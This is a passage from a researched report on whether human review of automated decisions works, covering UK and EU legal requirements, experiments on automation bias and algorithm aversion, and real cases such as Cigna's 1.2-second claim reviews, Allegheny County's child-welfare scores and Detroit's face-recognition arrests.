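- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
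- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO wants reviewers to consider each person's case before the decision takes effect, and organisations to keep a record of the review. Spot checks are not enough, because the cases that nobody checks have had no human involvement. Designing or building the system does not count as human involvement either, since it happens long before any particular case arises. So, at least in British data protection law, a bank's managers do not control each refusal merely because they chose and tested the system.

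The regulator accepts that people can make a decision by setting a simple rule in advance. If a shop takes only certain payment cards, a machine that rejects the others is carrying out a human decision. The same argument would probably fail for a bank that refuses everyone who scores below 40, because the score is an evaluation of the person and the machine makes that evaluation.

The ICO has also applied the test to recruitment. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their software only supported decisions, because a manager picked the candidates for the next stage. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the software marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read every answer. Although trained to review all the scores, the manager studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections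 as solely automated.

This seems right, and it shows why averages mislead. An employer could truthfully report that its managers spend hours reading applications, even if they spend none of that time on the applicants the software marked down, who are the most likely to need a reviewer. A rejected candidate is in much the same position as the loan applicant, whose case nobody examines further because of the low score.

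The guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the regulator planned to publish the finished version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming in mid-November. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, will probably not take effect before 2027. Until then, a British bank has a clear statutory phrase and a detailed draft, but no final word from the regulator on how to apply the phrase.

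### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and requires deployers to appoint people to do so. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

Article 14 deals with design. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

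- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The clerk's screen would probably fail the requirements on interpreting the output and noticing errors, though the clerk can override the result. The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because the clerk only has to be able to remain aware of the bias, and people can know about a bias and still have it.

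The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most damage. The Act does not require the two people to look at different evidence, so if both compare the same blurred photograph with the same file picture, they may well make the same mistake.

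Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where it controls them. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the old debt came from the bank's own files, this last duty might have led someone to check those files.

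Articles 14 and 26 therefore assign work to both companies. The software company must tell the bank about the system's limits, and the bank must oversee the system even if the software is good. This is close to what the philosophers' tracing condition was meant to secure, but the Act does not require any one person to understand both the system and her own responsibility for it.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU had planned to apply them to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been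 published* sets out. Some systems may remain exempt after those dates, because the Act generally covers a private company's older system only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin.

The articles may still have influence before then. The draft of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's guidance, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), cited Article 14 as a source of clarification about meaningful intervention under the GDPR.

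### The dispute over reforming Article 22

A separate bill, the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could change Article 22 itself. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new text would instead state that companies may take such decisions only in those three situations. Rijo sees this as an attempt to stop regulators reading the article as a prohibition. But the new text would still prohibit automated decisions in all other situations, so the change of wording might make little difference by itself.

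A smaller addition in the Commission's text could matter more. It would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, so a bank has difficulty using the contract exception if its staff could reasonably make the decision. The new wording would remove that difficulty. A bank with enough staff to decide every application could still automate all its refusals and involve a person only when an applicant objects.

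Governments were not keen. Their first counter-proposal, in February, was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to "the architecture of Article 22". Supporters of reform were unhappy with the general direction, and in June Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was leaving more power of interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

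The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council agreed its position on 21 October. If that position follows the February draft on Article 22, governments want to leave the article as it is. The present wording applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt a new law.

### Time, workload and error rates

All these texts describe the qualities a reviewer should have, such as authority, competence and training, but they cover the review itself in much less detail. None of them sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day. A clerk who has to get through 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Even with every qualification on the ICO's list, that clerk may not have time to ring an applicant about an old debt.

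They also do not specify how often a reviewer can agree with the machine before the agreement becomes suspect. A clerk who confirms 99 refusals in 100 may not be assessing them, or the system may be right 99 times in 100. The ICO sensibly suggests looking for evidence of genuine assessment, but this leaves a good deal to judgment. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, reports uncertainty about the scope of the rules and inconsistent practice on meaningful involvement.

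There are good reasons for some of this vagueness. A fixed number of minutes would be too long for an easy file and too short for a hard one. A required error-catching rate would be difficult to enforce in lending, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. But many mistakes are easier to check. Records show whether a debt is still outstanding, and a bank could mix files with known errors into its clerks' work and count how many they catch. None of the GDPR, the British Act or the AI Act requires this.

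## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch errors

Lawmakers who require human oversight assume that a trained person with enough authority will notice when a system is wrong. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong or biased and recording what they do with it.

The usual worry is automation bias, in which people trust a machine despite evidence against it. A clerk makes an error of commission by confirming a loan refusal despite having proof of repayment, and an error of omission by never opening a file because the system raised no alert. The clerk in the loan example had only the score of 31 and no evidence against it, so confirming the refusal was not automation bias in the strict sense.

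People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

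### How a review can add errors

Counting the errors that reviewers catch is not enough, because reviewers can also reject good advice. In an invented example, a bank's system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 150 errors, leaving 350, but introduces 190 new ones by overturning 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions. The total is 540 errors, 40 more than if nobody had checked.

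To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 190 of the 500 errors, or 38%. In general, the break-even catching rate is the rate of wrongful overturning multiplied by the number of correct decisions for every wrong one (here, 2% × 19). It therefore depends heavily on how good the system is. If the reviewer always overturns 2% of correct decisions, the invented figures look like this:

| System's errors in 10,000 decisions | Correct decisions the reviewer spoils | Catching rate needed to break even |
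|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| 500 | 190 | 38% |
| 200 | 196 | 98% |
| 100 | 198 | Impossible |

A reviewer who improves the results of a poor system can therefore worsen those of a good one. The obvious remedy is to overturn fewer correct decisions. If the reviewer intervened only on hard evidence, such as a receipt for a repaid debt, and wrongly overturned 0.2% of the correct decisions, catching 30% of the errors would leave 350 missed errors and 19 new ones, 369 in total.

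These totals treat every error as equally bad, which may not be what a lawmaker wants. If all 10,000 decisions are refusals, the original reviewer gives loans to 150 people who deserved them and 190 who did not. That makes more errors overall but leaves fewer people wrongly refused, and the woman in the loan example might be one of the 150. The bank bears much of the cost of the other 190 loans, though some of those borrowers will suffer too. A law meant to protect applicants could reasonably accept that trade-off.

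### Early experiments with risk scores

Some of the first evidence that reviewers introduce errors came from criminal justice. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked online workers to predict how risky it would be to release criminal defendants before trial, with the help of an algorithm's risk score. When the defendant was black rather than white, participants were 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the algorithm did and 21.5% less likely to predict a lower one. In terms of the calculation above, black defendants bore more of the harmful interventions.

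*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a second experiment from the same year, which added lending decisions and tested several ways of presenting the algorithm's advice. However the advice was presented, participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. They also did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. This is a serious problem for oversight, because reviewers who cannot tell good advice from bad will catch errors only by chance.

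Risk scores can also make people give risk more weight against other considerations, as Green and Chen (2020) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. For example, a government might lend money to poor families for house repairs, knowing that some will not repay. An official who sees a default risk on every file may start refusing the families the scheme was meant to help. This can happen even when every risk estimate is accurate, in which case checking the scores for errors would not reveal the problem.

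### Hiring and lending professionals with fair and biased advice

The experiment closest to the loan example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants, with or without advice from an AI system.

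The researchers needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for doing a job. Each also played a lending game. The player received 100 units of experimental money, worth about €4.30, which an investment turned into 300, and then decided how much to return to the lender. Players returned 108 on average, so the average loan barely made a profit.

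The researchers then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality. The generic programs strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023 each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 from a generic one. The conditions rather favoured oversight, because the researchers told people in the generic group that the program took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also displayed a grade for each characteristic, so a professional could see a man gaining points for being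 a man.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair program removed the preference for women, while the generic program led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The people checking the program did not stop it from discriminating, even though they had been warned and could see the bias on the screen.

Yet the professionals did not follow the advice closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either program's advice.

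Such weak advice could reverse a pattern of discrimination because a group's discrimination is measured as an average, and a slight pull in the same direction on thousands of choices can move an average a long way. Each professional could truthfully say that she had made up her own mind. The reviewers constantly disagreed with the system even though it influenced their decisions, which is a problem for any legal test based on whether a reviewer sometimes disagrees.

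Gaudeul and colleagues found that people were as likely to follow the biased program as the fair one. People overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences, with Germans favoring Germans and Italians favoring Italians. These preferences had about the same influence whether people had a fair program, a generic program or none, so the AI neither strengthened nor restrained their prejudices.

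The generic lending program, which discriminated, was right in 91.7% of cases and the fair one in 84.5%, though the researchers did not test either on a separate set of applicants, so both figures may be too high. Someone who wanted to earn the most had no obvious reason to resist the generic program. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. That seems a fair request, because a bank that tells its clerks to watch for discrimination but rewards them for profitable loans leaves them unsure which to put first.

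### Recruiters who follow a biased shortlist

People followed biased advice much more closely in a 2025 American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 online participants screen job applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was there to disguise the purpose of the experiment.

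The first round had no AI advice. In the other rounds, participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from the behaviour of three real language models, and also reversed it to favour the other group. For well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner, the estimated results were:

| Recommendations | Chance that the AI favoured white candidates | Chance that participants did |
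|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. The bias affected even participants who thought the recommendations were poor. For well-paid jobs, severe bias against white candidates made participants 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were with no advice.

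These effects are very large, but they are not clear evidence of automation bias. The four serious candidates were equally good, and having to choose three of the five candidates forced participants to prefer one group. Nothing in the CVs contradicted the AI, so using it to break the tie was not unreasonable in any single case. The harm came from the pattern across decisions, which is hard to spot for someone who sees only a few. To spot it, a real recruiter would probably need statistics on all the shortlists, including those of colleagues.

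This also helps to explain why the Joint Research Centre's professionals seemed so much more independent. The applicants they assessed differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons to prefer one or the other. They also did this kind of work for a living, whereas most of the American participants had little hiring experience. But the two experiments measured different things in different countries, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to expertise.

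### Experts doing work they know

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who had some relevant training, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

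On the easier pictures, cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, against 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and other differences, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in training (8.5% against 4.6%), which is a sensible way to rely on advice.

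The researchers think military education may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people became much more familiar with AI in between. The cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds, with 77% correct against 52% for the public, which is about the same as guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference.

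Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%, but these figures are probably too high. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier pictures and had AI advice on about 45% of them, or roughly 1,580 trials, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the correct advice matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. The comparison between the groups may still be informative, but the figures are not evidence that nearly half of all people refuse good advice.

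Admissions officers at a selective American university hardly reacted to small changes in an AI score. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 real applications during the 2022 admissions round. They built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the scores differed for 73.2% of them. For each application, the experiment randomly selected which model's score the officers saw.

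Seeing the higher of the two scores raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened. The standard error was 0.33 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 1.1 points. A gain that large would matter at a university that admitted only 5.4% of these applicants.

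The officers saw more than the score, including essays, letters of recommendation and the school's background, and the university never accepted or rejected anyone on the score alone. The experiment is therefore encouraging mainly for review of this kind, and less so for review by a clerk who sees only a score. It also doesn't show whether the officers caught errors, since there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

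Research outside the laboratory shows that expert overrides can be well informed or biased. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline, where staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the computer displayed it incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite research by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges replaced the recommended terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

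Expertise does not always protect people against biased advice. In an experiment in *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Neither group was biased without advice, but when a biased algorithm made recommendations, both sent the police more often if the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that researchers disagree on whether experts show automation bias, even when the AI's role is the same. On balance, experts seem to be misled less often when they have their own information about the case, but otherwise expertise does not reliably help.

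### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people chose between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan.

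For oversight, it matters whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both outcomes occurred in one of the pooled experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%, so human involvement raised the number of errors per 100 reviews from 27 to 31. In recognising birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%, so errors fell from 27 to 10 per 100.

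Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. If so, human review works best where reviewers could do the job well without the system. It would work less well in banks and government offices that bought the system because it did the job better than their staff. A reviewer can still do better than the system in particular cases, for example by knowing that a debt has been repaid, but the average result does not show whether the people in these experiments had that sort of advantage.

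The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and so far covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and the gap was wider than in the earlier analysis (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

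The two analyses measured how well people performed tasks, including speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so a poor average does not prove that reviewers miss errors. But it makes it hard to defend the common assumption that adding a person to an AI system can only make it safer.

### Which safeguards help

Explanations are the most popular safeguard, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference on average. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations than from AI that did not, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments differed in other ways, so the explanations may not be the cause. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests that explanations are more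 promising when people also get feedback on whether their decisions turned out to be right.

A lack of feedback may help explain why reviewers miss errors, because people cannot learn when to distrust a system if they never hear that it was wrong. The Joint Research Centre's professionals complained that they lacked such feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

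Changing the form of the advice may help more than explaining it. In the experiment on mental health emergencies, participants who saw a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation about whom to send kept their original, unbiased judgment, even though the algorithm was biased. A bank could similarly tell the clerk "the file contains an unpaid debt" instead of "refuse", which would give the clerk something definite to check.

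Another common proposal is for reviewers to decide before they see the AI's advice. Everyone in the West Point experiment did so, and the cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer. But since nobody saw the advice first, the experiment does not show how much the order helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the advice and verify it for themselves. Deciding first fits that description, provided that the reviewer has enough information to do so.

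Warnings alone seem less effective. The Joint Research Centre warned people that the generic program could lead to discrimination, but they followed it no less than the fair program. The experiment had no group without a warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it did not prevent the discrimination.

Some evidence suggests that training helps, but it is limited. The cadets' education may have helped them, but its effect is hard to separate from their other characteristics. In the hiring experiment, some participants began with an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants took the test before choosing candidates. In the paper itself, Wilson and colleagues more cautiously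 report shifts of about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job. The overall interaction between task order and job status was significant, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was.

Another approach is to give people only the parts of the task they do better than the AI, instead of having them check everything. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and the gain (g = 0.22) could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis has more evidence that dividing the work is associated with outperforming both the person and the AI alone (p = 0.031). At a bank, the system might estimate the chance of repayment while the clerk, instead of just approving or rejecting that estimate, confirms with the applicant that each debt in the file is real.

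### What laboratory tasks cannot show

All these experiments were short, and in most of them the participants had little at stake. The hiring professionals earned about €6 on average and the bankers about €4.40, and nobody lost a job or a house because of their decisions. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* (2020) criticises the practice of showing online workers a few sentences about a criminal case and treating their answers as evidence about courts. A judge has a professional reputation and years of practice, and sees the defendant in person. Real stakes could make people more careful than participants in an experiment, or more likely to agree with the system to avoid blame.

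Workload is also difficult to imitate. The hiring participants had four minutes for five CVs, a limit the researchers chose to resemble the pace of real screening, but they did this only four times. A clerk with 300 files a day does similar work all afternoon. Ziadeh and Knoche report that some overloaded people accept whatever the AI says while others stop using it, and that researchers do not yet understand why.

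Errors are also far more common in experiments than they would be at work. In the West Point experiment, about half of the advice was wrong, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A clerk whose system is right 99 times in 100 may go all morning without seeing an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A better system may therefore lower the share of errors a reviewer catches while raising the share they must catch to break even.

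Few researchers have measured how people's behaviour changes over months of using an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people decide, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 took into account that people's behaviour may change with repeated use. A clerk might check every file in the first week and almost none by the sixth month. A nurse who has seen too many false alarms may start ignoring real ones, which is known as alert fatigue. Experience can also help, if people learn which mistakes to expect from the system.

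A trial that only compares people who have the system with people who do not can mix these changes together. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving people the system at different times and later taking it away from some of them. Comparing new and long-standing users on the same day would show the effect of habit, and comparing people who have just lost the system with people who never had it would show whether users have lost the skill to decide alone. The second comparison matters for oversight because a clerk who can no longer assess an application without the score cannot tell when the score is wrong.

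## Records of human review in systems already in use

Workplace records are harder to interpret than experiments, because cases are not assigned at random and the organisation that runs the system often controls what outsiders see. But they cover professional reviewers whose decisions affect real people, and they can show how long the reviewers take and how often they disagree with the system.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

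The most extreme figures come from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that a computer did this work. The system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

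According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about five years of full-time work.

The reviews were so short because proper ones would have cost too much. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year as a result, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, while denying a claim in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the denials saved money only if the doctor's review cost very little.

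Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment. Patients still received the bills, and Cigna estimated that only 5% of them would appeal.

In a lawsuit brought by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". This is partly fair, because a list of accepted treatments is a rule that people wrote, more like the shop's list of payment cards in the ICO's guidance than a credit score. But Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected the idea that a director can keep that promise by pushing a button. The judge also wrote that doctors who spend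 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling assumed that the patients' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so it does not prove the 1.2-second figure. The judge also found that PxDx had not been used to refuse the claims of three of the six named patients. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, both sides were still gathering evidence and the court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action.

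### Profiling in Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. The questions sounded open, but according to the Berlin research institute HIIG, the computer accepted only preset answers, including 22 for the question about the main obstacle to returning to work. According to the yearly survey GISWatch, the program scored each piece of data from 0 to 8 and used the scores to calculate the person's profile.

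About a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up there, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of job programmes and denied them a right of appeal.

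The clerks met every applicant in person, so they were in a much better position to notice a mistake than the clerk in the loan example. But the interview reduced what they heard to a choice from a list of options. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted to change the system. The staff's low opinion of it did little for the people in the third profile, since a clerk may have to apply a result even if they think it is useless.

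### Child-welfare staff who resisted wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the program rated the risk that a child would be taken from home at 18 or more, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

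A technical fault then caused the program to read some records as zero and display the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the scores it should have shown. Among reports displayed with scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, since social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others.

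Staff were not as good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the program marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. This is a serious limitation, because an unnecessary investigation can itself harm a family.

The comparison mostly tests staff against the program's own corrected score, which may also be wrong, and many of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why staff did so well, but they suggest it helped that staff heard the call, had time to look up the correct records in the county's data system, and had learned the job before the program existed. This last advantage may disappear as the county hires people who have never worked without a score.

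### Recruiters on a Danish job site

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and invite suitable people to apply for vacancies. Since 2023 a program has suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy, and the recruiters are free to ignore its suggestions. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each way of choosing candidates, they divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

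| Way of choosing candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top suggestions, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters' picks from the suggestions | 0.79 |
| Recruiters' own searches, ignoring the suggestions | 0.81 |
| Recruiters' own searches after looking at the suggestions | 0.88 |

Review by the Danish recruiters narrowed the gap but did not close it. The balance improved as they looked more closely, from the candidates they glanced at to those whose CVs they opened to those they contacted. This is almost the opposite of the American hiring experiment, in which participants copied the AI's moderate bias. The Danish recruiters could not see names, photos or genders and could search the whole database, whereas the Americans had to pick three people out of five.

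It is odd that looking at a less balanced list should improve a recruiter's own search, and Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers cannot say how this happens. One possible explanation is that the two sets of vacancies differed from the start, since recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, not only those qualified for a given job, so it is evidence about gender balance and does not show whether recruiters caught the program's mistakes about who would suit the work.

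### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Police officers who use face recognition have sometimes trusted it far too much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in London, where police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. It also describes the first known arrest in the United States caused by a faulty match, in which Detroit police arrested a Black man even though the match was clearly wrong. The city's police chief later admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

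The man, Robert Williams, sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone on the basis of a match alone, or put a matched person in a photo line-up unless independent evidence links that person to the crime. The line-up rule is important because face-recognition software selects people who look like the suspect. A witness who then picks out the same person may be responding to the same resemblance, so the identification may not independently confirm the match.

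Detroit's rules are stricter in one respect than the EU's AI Act, which lets the two people who verify a match rely on the same evidence. Officers can still arrest the wrong person if they accept weak evidence as independent.

### What the reviewers had to work with

The workplaces with the most detailed records differed in several ways that probably affected the quality of review:

| | Information besides the machine's result | Time | Obstacles to disagreeing |
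|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Patients' files, which doctors did not open | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | A monthly scorecard of how many cases each doctor cleared |
| Allegheny County | The phone call and the county's records | Enough to look up the records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores |
| Jobindex | The whole CV database | Enough to view 84 CVs for a typical vacancy | None, as the suggestions are optional |

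Independent information probably mattered most. The staff in Allegheny County could correct the scores because the right records were on another screen. Reviewers also need time to use such information. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be why the gender balance varied so much from month to month.

Cigna's doctors had the formal power to approve any claim, but this did not help patients whose files they never opened. A modest obstacle does not necessarily stop reviewers from disagreeing with a system. In Allegheny County, staff declined about a third of the investigations marked as mandatory, even though this required asking a supervisor. Cigna's scorecards were probably a greater obstacle to careful review, because doctors who stopped to read files would have cleared fewer cases than their colleagues.

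The organisations also had different incentives. Cigna saved money on each refusal, whereas Allegheny County had limited staff for investigations and good reason to send them to the right families. Three workplaces are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but they suggest that the loan clerk's authority to reverse a refusal is unlikely to help the applicant by itself.

### Whether requiring a reviewer can make things worse

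Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that laws requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. He collected 41 laws, bills and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. He concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

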